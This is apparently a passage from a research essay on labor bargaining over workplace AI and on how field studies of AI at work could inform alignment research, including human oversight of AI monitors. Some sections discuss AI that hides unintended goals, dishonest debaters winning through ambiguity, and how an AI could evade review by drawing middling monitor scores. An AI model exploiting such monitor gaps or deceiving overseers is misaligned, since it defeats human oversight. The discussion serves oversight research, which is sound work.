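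Case studies of two large companies with organized workforces can't establish what usually happens, even in these countries. Kuldova (2025) gives a much gloomier account in *Algorithmic Governance, Power, and Social Dialogue in White-Collar Work in Norway*. Drawing on several research projects, she describes union representatives as so outmatched by employers, technology companies and auditors that they are "negotiating the impossible".

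### TikTok's moderators in Berlin

German law gives workers much less control over whether their jobs continue. In 2025 TikTok planned to cut 150 jobs in its Berlin trust and safety department and 15 in its live-streaming department, out of about 400 in the city. AI or outside contractors would take over the work, according to Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring* (2025).

The union ver.di called a one-day strike on July 23. After five one-day strikes, a four-day strike began on September 23, the European Federation of Journalists reported. The strikers' slogan was "We trained your machines, pay us what we deserve!" They wanted severance of three years' salary and a 12-month extension of their notice periods. Net Influencer reported that TikTok described the plan as a way to "streamline workflows" by concentrating the team in fewer locations, and said it was discussing it with the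 works council.

The works council also argued that the AI wasn't good enough because it repeatedly marked posts with rainbow flags as "controversial" or "hate speech", according to heise's *Berlin*. This criticism may have been fair, but it gave the moderators little legal leverage. Under section 112 of the Works Constitution Act, a works council can use arbitration to get a *social plan*, which compensates people for losing their jobs, but not to make the employer keep the department open.

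That is roughly how the dispute ended. An arbitration board set severance of at least €17,000, rising with length of service, plus €3,000 per child, €5,000 for a disability and a bonus for anyone who gave up the right to sue over the dismissal. Workers whose right to live in Germany depended on their contract got limited extensions. Ver.di ended its campaign without a collective agreement, and about 150 people lost their jobs, according to the news aggregator Particle, in *TikTok Berlin Moderation Layoffs Finalized as Social Plan Is Set*.

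For a moderator earning a hypothetical €40,000 a year, three years' pay would have been €120,000, about seven times the minimum. The strikes may have improved the final terms, but nobody can tell by how much without knowing what TikTok would have paid if there had been no strikes.

### What US law requires

American employers generally don't have to negotiate with workers unless they have a union, and most private-sector workers don't. Where there is a union, section 8(d) of the National Labor Relations Act requires both sides to bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". These are the *mandatory subjects*, and an employer can refuse to discuss anything else.

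The friendliness score would probably be a mandatory subject of bargaining if it affected pay or discipline. A decision to replace the whole call center with AI is harder to classify. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company didn't have to bargain over closing part of its business for economic reasons, but did have to bargain over the effects on its workers, such as severance. An employer would argue that replacing the call center with AI was such a closure, and a union would argue that the same work was continuing with cheaper labor.

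| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who negotiates | Works council, where staff have elected one | Union, where workers have one |
| What triggers the right | Technology that could monitor staff | A mandatory subject |
| What happens in a deadlock | An arbitration board decides | The employer can usually impose its final offer |
| What workers can do then | Live with the board's decision or challenge it in court | Strike, unless a contract forbids it |

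### The Hollywood writers' terms

Members of the Writers Guild of America (WGA) struck for 148 days in 2023. AI began as one of their lesser demands, but no issue resonated more during the strike (Fortune, 2023). Writers worried that studios would generate first drafts with AI and hire writers only to revise them, which pays much less than original work (Harvard Law School, *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections*, 2023).

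The union's answer is Article 72 of its contract, which the WGA (2023) published in full:

| Paragraph | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A | Defines generative AI as AI that learns patterns from data and produces content | Excludes AI that only does analysis, such as a program that predicts a script's earnings |
| B | AI is not a writer, and its text is not "literary material" | Doesn't forbid studios to generate text |
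| C | A studio that gives a writer AI text to work from must disclose this, and the text can't reduce the writer's pay, credit or rights | The writer may not find out if the studio keeps quiet |
| D | Writers need the studio's consent to use AI and must follow its policies | Writers can hide their use too |
| E | A studio can't require a writer to use AI that writes | It can require other AI, such as a plagiarism detector |
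| F | Both sides keep their legal rights, so some writers can still argue that AI training on their scripts needs permission | Doesn't settle whether they are right |
| G | Each studio must meet the union at least twice a year, if asked, to discuss its use of AI | Doesn't require agreement |

Paragraph C is the most carefully designed. In one of the contract's examples, a studio asks Writer A to rewrite an AI-generated screenplay. The studio must pay A at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the extra amount due when a writer starts with no assigned material. If Writer B later revises A's version, B gets the rewrite rate. Suppose a screenplay cost $100,000 and a rewrite $40,000. Without paragraph C, the studio could save $60,000 by generating the first draft with AI and paying A only for a rewrite. With it, the studio saves nothing on A's fee, so it has little reason to use an AI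 draft unless the draft helps.

This clause is cleverer than a ban because it removes the reward for generating a draft without requiring the union to prove how the draft was made. If the studio claims a person wrote the AI draft, it has to identify that person and say what it paid them. But the clause protects only writers whom a studio hires, and doesn't stop the studio from hiring fewer of them.

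The 2026 negotiations kept all of these terms and changed only paragraph G. A studio must now notify the union in writing if it sells an unaffiliated company a license to train a public, commercial AI system on writers' scripts in order to create new outputs. If the union asks, the studio must also meet with it to discuss the license, "including remuneration, if any" (WGA, 2026). Studios don't have to give this notice when they train their own internal models or license scripts to an affiliate. The clause doesn't entitle writers to any of the money. The contract runs until May 1, 2030, according to the WGA's summary of the 2026 deal.

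### Clauses won and clauses enforced

Other American unions have won similar terms. The 60-person bargaining unit at CBS News 24/7 ratified a contract in April 2026 that gives members advance notice of new generative AI systems and lets them decline a byline when the company uses AI (WGA East, 2026). CJR's *In a volatile landscape for AI and labor rights* reports that ABC News agreed not to lay off current employees because of generative AI.

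The ABC clause goes further but may be harder to enforce. If the company cuts ten jobs one year after introducing an AI system, it can blame falling advertising revenue, and the union would have to show that AI was the real reason. The byline clause is easier to enforce because a reporter can see whether her name is on the story.

There is much less evidence about enforcement than about contracts. In its AI guidance, updated in November 2026, the Writers Guild of America West promises to enforce the AI terms strongly and asks members to contact the union if they are given AI material or told to use AI. It also tells them to refuse AI transcription of pitch meetings because it considers a transcript free written work. The guidance's long list of union actions includes court briefs, letters to studios and support for legislation, but no grievance or arbitration under Article 72.

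Studios may be complying, or the union may settle disputes privately. Writers may also not recognize AI drafts, or may not want to accuse someone who might hire them again. A union could get some idea of which explanation is right by surveying members anonymously about what they had received and whether anyone had disclosed its source.

The Norwegian call centers are a clearer case of enforcement because an outside authority examined a system already in use and ruled against it.

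### Shipt shoppers audit their own pay

Shipt, a grocery delivery company owned by Target, classifies its delivery workers, called shoppers, as independent contractors. The National Labor Relations Act excludes contractors, so shoppers had no right to notice, information or bargaining when the company changed its pay algorithm in 2020. The old formula, which was public, paid $5 per order plus 7.5% of the customer's bill. The new one accounted for factors such as driving distance and shopping time. Shipt said it would be fairer but didn't publish it.

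*Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) describes a tool that organizers used to collect shoppers' pay data. Before that, the organizers had asked shoppers for screenshots of their pay histories and copied the figures into a spreadsheet by hand. With the tool, shoppers texted their screenshots to a phone number, software read the amounts, and shoppers could request a summary of their own pay by text. The organizers chose text messages over a website because many shoppers didn't own a computer. They also helped decide the research questions and edited the messages.

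Because the old formula was public, the researchers could work out what it would have paid for every new order. For example, one shopper received $14.00 for an order of $187.55. The old formula would have paid

$5 + 0.075 × $187.55 = $19.07.

After removing unreliable records, the researchers had 5,271 orders from 140 shoppers, and 3,119 of those orders used the new algorithm. It paid the average shopper 57 cents more per order. But about 41% of shoppers earned less than they would have under the old formula, and half of those lost at least 10%. The same people tended to lose every week. Shipt could have truthfully said that average pay had gone up, and no individual shopper could have shown what was wrong with that claim.

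The comparison is convincing for these 140 people because it applies both formulas to the same orders. It doesn't show that 41% of Shipt's roughly 200,000 shoppers took a pay cut, because organizers recruited participants through social media and worker forums, and shoppers who suspected a cut had more reason to send screenshots.

The study's estimate that 35% of shifts paid less than the state minimum wage before tips is much rougher, because the researchers measured each shift from the first delivery to the last. This counts breaks as work but leaves out the shopping before the first delivery.

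Some shoppers went on strike in Birmingham, Alabama, in October 2020. Calacci and Pentland don't report any concession from Shipt, and they acknowledge that no group of workers had used the tool without researchers' help by the time they published. The shoppers got the information and expert help that a union would want, but Shipt didn't have to negotiate.

### The employers' case

Employers complain most often about delay. The employment lawyers' alliance Ius Laboris warns that German companies could fall behind foreign competitors. It says about 80% of IT applications can reveal something about their users' performance or behavior. If that is enough to require the works council's agreement, a company that introduces 50 applications a year may need it for 40 of them. Luther complains that some councils obstruct software simply to exercise their rights. Both groups advise employers, so they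 probably hear more about the negotiations that go badly.

The complaint about volume is still reasonable, since a spell-checker needs less scrutiny than a friendliness score. A framework like the German telecommunications company's is a good answer because it lets the two sides agree once on rules for low-risk software and spend their time on the rest.

Confidentiality is a more difficult problem. A company may not want to tell a union about a product that its competitors don't yet know about, and a vendor may refuse to explain its model. The Hollywood contract's terms on streaming audiences, though unrelated to AI, offer a possible solution. If the union disputes whether a show was popular enough to earn its writers a bonus, an independent auditor inspects the confidential figures and reports only yes or no. An auditor could answer questions like "Did any manager open an individual agent's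 score?" in the same way.

Employers also want flexibility, because AI changes faster than contracts do. A clause that forbids a particular product will soon be out of date. Paragraph C of the writers' agreement instead covers pay and disclosure, so it applies the same way whether a studio uses the 2023 version of ChatGPT or a much better model.

Doellgast argues that involving workers can benefit companies too, because employees often know what is wrong with a technology and how to make it more useful. Other fieldwork supports this. Nurses in the Thai eye clinics, for example, could have told Google's researchers about the poor light before the system began rejecting photos. The problem might not have come up in formal bargaining, though, since a negotiation about job losses may leave little time to discuss lighting.

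There is no good estimate of how much bargaining delays AI systems or improves them. Much of the German research consists of detailed case studies, such as those of two companies in Wotschack, Butollo and colleagues (2023), *Co-determining Algorithmic Management and Artificial intelligence at work?*. These can show how an agreement changed a system, but not how quickly the same company would have introduced it without one, or whether staff would then have ignored it. A company with 20 call centers could find out by involving worker representatives before it chose the software at ten randomly selected centers, and after it chose at the other ten. It would need to measure how long each center took to start using the software properly, as well as how long it took to launch.

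## Why field findings seldom reach alignment research

Few alignment researchers seem to read or respond to studies of the people who use monitoring software, and they don't have to, whereas a German employer has to respond if its works council objects to the software. The evidence that few do is indirect and comes mostly from comparisons of two research communities. *AI safety* research, which includes most alignment research, is mainly about how models behave and whether people could lose control of more capable ones. *AI ethics* research is about harms such as discrimination and surveillance, and it includes most work on how AI affects employees.

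### Two counts of the divide

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied which AI safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords and had a language model remove the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They labelled a paper "safety" if it matched only safety keywords, "ethics" if only ethics keywords, and "mixed" if both. They labelled authors in the same way, based on their papers.

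Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-author ties were within safety or within ethics. Random pairing would have produced about half, so the divide is real. But the 83.1% seems to leave out all the mixed authors, who were 51% of the total. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' ties and 68.2% of ethics authors' ties stayed within their own group. For every 100 ties between the two groups, those shares imply about 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics, and

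(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 83.1%.

The figures match exactly when ties to mixed authors are excluded. Anyone who had published one safety paper and one ethics paper counted as mixed, so the headline figure omits the people most likely to work across the two fields.

A chain of shared co-authors can connect two researchers who have never worked together. Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics authors. (The abstract says 5% of papers, but the results are for authors.) When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% were still on 86.4% of the chains. Most of the concentration therefore comes from some people having a great many co-authors, not from a special role in linking the two fields.

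For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety researchers and labs. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how much it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. On both scales, 95.4% of the papers scored low. Only 32 papers mainly attacked the other field's approach, so indifference is much more common than hostility, at least in print.

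The 95.4% figure depends on a demanding standard, under which a passing mention counts as disengagement. Forty percent of the safety papers referred to ethics in some way. An alignment paper that cited the RadPlan study to justify an experiment on fading skills would probably still count as disengaged. The model's scores are also less reliable than they look, because the researchers' own ratings of a subset agreed only moderately with them at first. Agreement rose to kappas of 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their ratings.

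Neither study counts how often alignment papers cite workplace fieldwork. Both compare safety with ethics, using keywords, conferences or a model's rating to tell them apart. Roytburg and Miller leave out the main conferences on human-computer interaction, where much of the fieldwork on AI at work appears. They also split the subject of oversight, counting "scalable oversight" as safety and "meaningful human control" as ethics. It would be fairly easy to take 100 field studies of AI at work, list every paper that cites them, and count how many are about alignment.

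Other studies give some idea of what such a count would show. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that participatory methods are almost entirely absent from the safety papers they reviewed. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) searched the titles and abstracts of generative AI papers from five leading companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' mentioned any of a list of high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance and misinformation. After adjusting for shared authorship, about nine of the companies' roughly 1,500 papers mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance.

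Alignment researchers study social questions, but they can study some of them without fieldwork. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), annotators identified 497 papers on alignment and judged that 291 addressed a social aspect. The topics included bias and persuasion, which a researcher can study with a dataset and a model.

### What the researchers say

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17. Among those surveyed, 32 worked mainly in technical areas, 26 in sociotechnical areas, 25 in governance and 10 in normative work such as philosophy. The questions were about "human research", which meant any direct collection of data from people, including surveys and lab experiments as well as fieldwork.

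In the survey, researchers in every area valued human research more than they practiced it. They were also more interested in doing field studies than lab studies. The survey didn't include the same questions about benchmarks or proofs, so the gap between interest and practice may reflect that busy researchers wish they did more of everything.

Participants also rated methods for dealing with four risks. Some methods involved people, such as testing a feature with users, and others didn't, such as building an automated benchmark. Bo and colleagues estimated how much more useful participants found the human methods, on a five-point scale. For sociotechnical researchers considering a serious, present risk, the advantage was 0.74 points. It was 0.32 points smaller for technical researchers (*p* = 0.017), 0.33 smaller for future risks and 0.38 smaller for less serious ones. Adding these estimates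 together gives the following advantage for human methods:

| Risk | Sociotechnical researchers | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions in courts, medicine and hiring (serious, present) | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Programmers losing their skills (less serious, present) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Human extinction (serious, future) | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Languages dying out (less serious, future) | 0.03 | −0.29 |

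Technical researchers therefore still preferred human methods when the problem was biased decisions, but were close to neutral about them when it was extinction. One method offered for the extinction problem was to interview teams that had deployed powerful AI systems about any worrying behavior, which closely resembles the fieldwork in this area.

When asked what had kept them from doing human research, respondents rated lack of time highest, at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4. Funding came next at 2.3, then access to participants at 1.8. Harm to their careers scored only 0.9. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had to abandon a planned $300,000 study of people using AI after losing a grant. A governance researcher said that fieldwork might take ten times as long and produce a smaller study.

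Some interviewees doubted the research itself. A governance interviewee called existing trials of people working with AI "really methodologically poorly designed", and a technical interviewee suspected that qualitative evidence was easier to manipulate. Technical researchers were also less sure how to run human studies, so some of their doubts may come from unfamiliarity.

The sample probably makes the field look more receptive to human research than it is. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly among attendees of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's conference, which exists partly to bring the two communities together. Only seven of the 93 worked in industry. The interviewees had volunteered to talk about studying people, so they presumably already favored it. The difference between technical and sociotechnical researchers across the whole field may well be larger than 0.32.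 The barrier ratings have a similar problem, because someone who has never thought of interviewing a user won't report that lack of time prevented it.

### Where a finding gets lost

Suppose the invented insurance study is published. It found that claims handlers accept an AI system's recommendations partly because changing one brings awkward questions from a team leader. This finding should interest anyone whose safety plan relies on people correcting an AI system, but it could fail to reach them at several points.

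Alignment researchers may never come across field research on how organizations deploy AI. In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) describe how research on fairness in machine learning and research on AI safety developed separately. Fairness research grew from a workshop into its own conference. AI safety had no independent conference when they wrote, and drew support from industry leaders and from philanthropists worried about existential risk. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, found that the safety community also developed through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. According to a summary of their work in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. An unknown ethnographer who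 publishes at a human-computer interaction conference lacks both an audience and a reputation in that community.

An alignment researcher who does read the study may not see it as a finding about AI. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, point out that people who use the word "alignment" often disagree about what they are trying to align. Some mean the goals of future, very powerful systems, others mean the measurable behavior of a model, and others mean a deployed system together with its social setting. The insurance study fits only the last meaning, because the team leader would still ask her questions if the company replaced the model with a better one.

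An alignment researcher may accept that the office matters and want to test a way of helping people catch a model's errors. To do that, she needs to know how many more errors people let through when correcting the model leads to questions. The field study doesn't provide that number, and neither do the study of the eight tutors or the interviews with developers about coding agents. Such numbers can be hard to get. Strauss and colleagues note that companies hold detailed records of how people use their models but have commercial and legal reasons not to share them.

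Even if the field researcher goes back and counts, the result may come too late, because a field study can take more than a year to appear. An alignment researcher can run a new benchmark on this month's model and may reasonably wonder whether a finding about an older model still holds. One of Bo's interviewees said that human studies can't always keep up with frequently updated models.

These problems make each other worse. Field researchers who never meet alignment researchers won't know which measurement alignment researchers need, and alignment researchers who read a field paper without it have little reason to look for another. The missing measurement is probably the most important cause. If everyone attended the same conference, more alignment researchers would hear about the team leader's questions, but they still couldn't represent her in an experiment without that measurement.

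### Would field findings help with future systems?

Some alignment researchers might reply that they miss little by overlooking field studies. Whether they're right depends partly on what AI safety covers. If it covers all work that aims to reduce harm from AI, a study of overworked child welfare screeners belongs to it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that this definition is appealing but conflicts with how the field's researchers and organizations talk about their work.

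Many alignment researchers worry about a highly capable system that pursues a goal nobody intended and hides it until people can no longer interfere. Fieldwork on present tools can't reveal much about that danger. RadPlan had no secret goal for an observer to notice. If a future system did have one, an ethnographer might watch it for two years and see it behave just as a trustworthy system would. Jha and colleagues add that some researchers expect the incompetence of today's systems to be temporary. In that view, a paper about a model that rejects dark photos describes a fault that engineers will soon fix.

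Jha and colleagues also argue that alignment goals can conflict. If developers make a model hallucinate less, it will mislead fewer people, but it may also become better at deceiving its overseers. This is plausible, and they suggest testing it. Most workplace findings don't raise this problem, because reducing caseloads or simplifying an override form doesn't make the model more capable.

Another complaint is that critics of AI often don't say what an engineer should change. Roytburg and Miller call this the "scoping argument". A call for justice may be right, but an engineer can't learn from it how to train a model differently. The critics, in turn, make the "distraction argument", that speculation about catastrophe takes money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Roytburg and Miller's data show no obvious sign of this, with 2,874 purely safety papers and 2,959 purely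 ethics papers. But paper counts are weak evidence about money, and the sample included the two main ethics conferences, while much safety research appears outside conferences.

Raji and Dobbe (2024) give the critics a stronger answer in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They compared real failures with problems from an influential 2016 research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues.

One of the problems was how a system can learn by trial and error without doing harm. In two fatal crashes, safety features worked as designed, but people didn't use them. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review recordings of the drivers but, according to the accident investigators, "rarely did so". In a 2016 Tesla crash in Florida, the driver could override Autopilot but had come to rely on it too much.

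Another was *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising a system when checking its work properly is too expensive or difficult. A cancer center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on an adviser based on IBM's Watson. The developers couldn't get patient records because of privacy law, so they used medical guidelines and journal articles instead. The system's advice was often too general to help, and it couldn't adapt when a new drug changed how doctors treated some lung cancers. The center shut the project down before any doctor trusted the system enough to use it on patients.

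Raji and Dobbe conclude from cases like these that researchers should study engineering practice as well as theory, consult more of the people affected, and check their ideas about safety against real events. Dobbe made a similar case in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report.

They chose cases to fit the problems on the list, so the cases can't show how often the organization is the main cause of a failure. They also say safeguards must develop through continual checks against real cases. That works for car crashes, because engineers can learn from each one. It can't be the rule for a disaster that people might not survive, so alignment researchers are right to work on dangers that have no case studies yet.

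The alignment researchers' complaint about usefulness is weaker. A paper that doesn't identify anything anyone could change deserves the criticism, but the change doesn't have to be in the model. After the Tempe crash, one obvious remedy was for Uber's managers to watch the recordings. The specialist review of rejected photos in the Thai eye clinics didn't change the model either.

The argument about future systems is sound when applied to the model's goals, and field research can't replace tests for deception. But the argument doesn't justify ignoring evidence about the people who would act on those tests. If a monitoring system flags something alarming, someone will have to read the alert, believe it and have the authority to stop the work, perhaps on a morning with sixty other alerts. The much higher stakes might make that person far more careful than a claims handler. However, Uber's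 managers knew that a test car could kill someone, and they still rarely checked on the drivers.

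## How field findings can be turned into alignment work

If someone has described a cause precisely enough to measure, an alignment researcher can test whether it makes people stop checking, even though she can't bring Uber's managers into a laboratory.

### From an observation to a test

The table follows the invented claims handler, who accepts an AI system's recommendations partly because changing one leads to awkward questions.

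| Step | With the claims handler |
|---|---|
| Describe the mechanism | Her team leader asks about changes and never about acceptances |
| Define the construct | The cost of disagreeing, meaning the extra effort and scrutiny that follow a change |
| Choose a measure | Minutes and questions per change, minus the same for an acceptance |
| Test it | Give two random groups the same AI errors, question one group about its changes, and count the errors each corrects |
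| Check it in the field | Stop the questions in some real teams and see whether they correct more errors |

Naming the construct is the easiest step to get wrong. A researcher who calls the handler's problem "workload" will test it by giving people more cases and learn nothing about the team leader. The field check matters because a stranger's questions in an experiment may worry people much less than questions from someone who decides their bonus.

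### A worked example with middling scores

In Douglas County's child welfare meetings, caseworkers got no direction from middling risk scores, and the only two scores that changed a decision were high. Teams explained away other high scores, so they were more likely to notice an extreme score than to agree with it.

Suppose a company's AI agents write code, and a monitoring program gives each agent session a warning score from 1 to 20. Human reviewers choose which sessions to open. The field finding suggests that seeing a high or low score will change which sessions they open, but seeing a middling score will make almost no difference, even when it is a useful warning.

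The last condition is there because Douglas caseworkers may have been right to ignore a score of 12, since predicted removal rates differed little across the middle of their scale. In the invented figures below, by contrast, a session with a mid-range score is 2.6 times as likely as the average session to contain a serious fault, so reviewers have a good reason to open it.

The construct is the influence of a score on the reviewer. For a score *s*, the measure is

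influence(*s*) = P(opens the session | *s* shown) − P(opens the session | *s* hidden).

Reviewers might open more high-scoring sessions even without seeing the scores, if they notice the same warning signs as the monitor. The researchers would therefore hide scores at random, as Grimon and Mills did in Larimer County. Part of that trial's analysis estimated a single trend as scores rose, which could miss a flat stretch in the middle, so this test would compare three score bands. The researchers would also plant the faults so that they know which sessions contain one.

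| Score | Sessions per 1,000 | Sessions with a serious fault | Opened, score hidden | Opened, score shown, if the prediction holds | Opened, score shown, if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 800 | 4 | 20% | 8% | 8% |
| 9–14 | 180 | 9 | 30% | 31% | 48% |
| 15–20 | 20 | 6 | 45% | 85% | 85% |

If the prediction holds, the scores still help. Reviewers open 137 sessions instead of 223 and catch about eight of the 19 faults instead of six, assuming they spot every fault in a session they open. But six of the 11 faults they miss have middling scores, so an AI system could hide its misbehavior without getting a low score, as long as reviewers skip sessions with the score it does get.

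With 400 reviewers handling 90 sessions each, the margin of error would be about two percentage points for middling scores and six for high ones. The margins would be somewhat larger if we account for the tendency of one person's decisions to resemble each other. The study would be big but feasible. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans and deceptive answers.

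An influence near zero in the middle and large at both ends would support the prediction, while a rise like the one in the last column would refute it. Another possible explanation is that the mandatory label in Allegheny County influenced staff more than the number did. To test this, the researchers could attach "review required" to a random half of the high scores. If high scores matter only when they carry the label, the explanation about extremes is wrong.

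Counting opened sessions isn't enough. When Larimer's teams could see the score, they didn't investigate more high-scoring children, yet fewer children were injured. The researchers should also count how many faults reviewers catch, especially those the monitor scored too low. Shi and colleagues show why an overall average can mislead. When an AI model split a task into parts and suggested answers, the accuracy of groups of three raters rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on questions that the comparison model had got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The study's design can't establish that the assistance caused the drop, but a safety team that looked only at overall accuracy would have missed it.

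For the field check, a researcher could sit with the company's own reviewers while the software still hides some scores. She might find that they sort the queue by score and go home before they reach the middle. The experiment would have missed that if it presented sessions one at a time.

### What the experiment leaves out

Douglas caseworkers argued about each family as a team and opened the score only after they had formed an opinion, whereas the reviewers in the experiment work alone and see the score first. The field finding is therefore a good source for the prediction but weak evidence for it. The experiment also leaves out the months in which staff get to know a tool, the supervisor who might overturn a decision, and the thought of a child getting hurt.

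A measure of which sessions reviewers open leaves out the families. It can't capture a parent's objection to being scored at all, so a researcher who keeps only what she can measure will drop that objection without having decided that it was wrong.

### The call for social scientists

Alignment researchers have wanted help with the human side of their work for years. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) discusses *debate*, a proposed way to supervise AI that knows more than its supervisor. Two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Whether this works depends on how well people judge. AI in 2019 couldn't hold a real debate, so Irving and Askell proposed testing this with human debaters.

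In Irving and Askell's prototype, two debaters saw a photo of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about which animal it showed. The judge could check only one pixel from each debater. The honest debater usually won in informal play. But in a debate about theoretical computer science, a layperson picked the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest expert never realized what had gone wrong. Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions the next time. They also announced that OpenAI was hiring full-time social scientists to continue the experiments.

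According to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, later OpenAI studies showed that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Researchers proposed cross-examination to address the ambiguity, but more recent human experiments had not used it. The institute also wants a 2025 debate method tested on people.

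Irving later became the institute's chief scientist. *AI alignment is a human problem*, which he wrote with Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and two others, names five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgement, contested values, limited attention, limited ability to think through alternatives, and limited expertise. A caseload of 863 is an example of limited attention. The case of the claims handler's team leader doesn't fit easily under any of the five, because the handler may have noticed the error and know the right answer.

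This line of work has brought much more psychology than fieldwork into alignment. But the institute's agenda includes one item that comes close to a field finding: trials in which auditors see almost nothing but harmless activity and have to catch a rare failure. Bainbridge described this problem in 1983. The experiment on middling scores would fit under this item.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw on interviews with developers who treated an agent's plan as proof of what it would do, and on research on fading skills. They recommend building deliberate pauses into agents' interfaces, rotating overseers before they tire, and providing practice that preserves skills. They also warn of a feedback loop in which careless approvals become training data that reinforces the approved mistakes in the next model. These proposals still need testing. Passi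 was also an author of the interview study, which is partly why its finding reached AI design.

### Safety tests that include people

Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, gave fieldwork a formal place in safety testing. They divided evaluation into three layers: what a model can produce, what happens when people use it, and how it affects larger systems such as a hospital or a labor market. They cite Elish and Watkins's study of the sepsis nurses as an example of the third layer. Most of the existing generative AI evaluations they collected were in the first layer.

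Later studies suggest that the other two layers haven't caught up. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources. Developers reported little about social impacts, and their reporting on bias and environmental impacts was declining. Developers told the researchers that they gave such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped sell the product or satisfy a rule. But the study deliberately left out effects that depend on deployment, such as changes in people's jobs, so it can't show whether tests in the second and third layers have become more common.

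A test that includes people can still fall outside the second layer. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that most safety tests with human participants use them to rate a model's outputs. A rater can say whether an answer is harmful, but her rating doesn't show how a month of using the model would affect her own judgement.

Some researchers have started building tests from real events. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) bases its simulated conversations on documented cases of psychological harm, because experts trying to predict harms can miss ones that have already occurred. These cases don't come from fieldwork, and they mostly involve harm serious enough for someone to report. Still, a researcher could use the same method with workplace field notes, for example by turning the fruit-fly shortcut from the biology lab into a test of whether other agents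 take the same shortcut.

### Public input into a model's rules

Developers have also asked the public how models should behave. In STELA (Bergman et al., 2024), researchers asked four historically underrepresented groups in the United States to discuss a chatbot's answers, then drew out the norms behind their reactions. For Collective Constitutional AI in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules, then trained a model on the resulting rules. That model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own rules and was about equally capable.

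The successor, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each prompt, with five to 20 prompts per person. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI model applying its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

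A researcher reading people's explanations noticed that they wanted the model to recognize an indirect hint of suicide. The automated method for proposing rules missed this. OpenAI says it will need the automated method for larger groups, so it may lose the comments that are hardest to express as a ranking.

This is consultation on Arnstein's ladder, because OpenAI chose the prompts, made the decisions, and didn't check its final proposals with the participants. It did change the rules, which is more than many consultations achieve. But people who rank sample answers at home are reporting preferences, and a nurse might prefer a cautious answer in a survey but find it useless with a patient waiting. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes continued investment in public feedback. Part of that investment would be well used observing some of the same people as they use the model at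 work.

### Who pays for it

Bo and colleagues argue that the wording of grants discourages human research before anyone has written a proposal. One of their examples is the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million led by UK AISI. The example is a little unfair, since the fund's agenda includes studies of human judgement. The British government did, however, call alignment one of the "most urgent technical challenges of our time", according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. UK AISI says its 2025 grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, so the largest would easily cover the $300,000 study that one of Bo's interviewees had to abandon.

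Philanthropists pay for some of this work too. Shi and colleagues were funded by Coefficient Giving, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and a research mentorship program. Such funding can support experiments with raters, but a year of fieldwork in a benefits office is harder to fit into a grant because the ethnographer can't say in advance which mechanism she will find. A funder could pay for the fieldwork first and reserve a second grant for testing the findings.

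### Human-washing

If funders and conferences start to expect human subjects, some researchers will add them for appearance. Bo and colleagues call this "human-washing" and worry that human research could become an item on a checklist. It resembles participation-washing, in which a company pretends that people had a say, except that here a researcher pretends that data from people support her conclusion.

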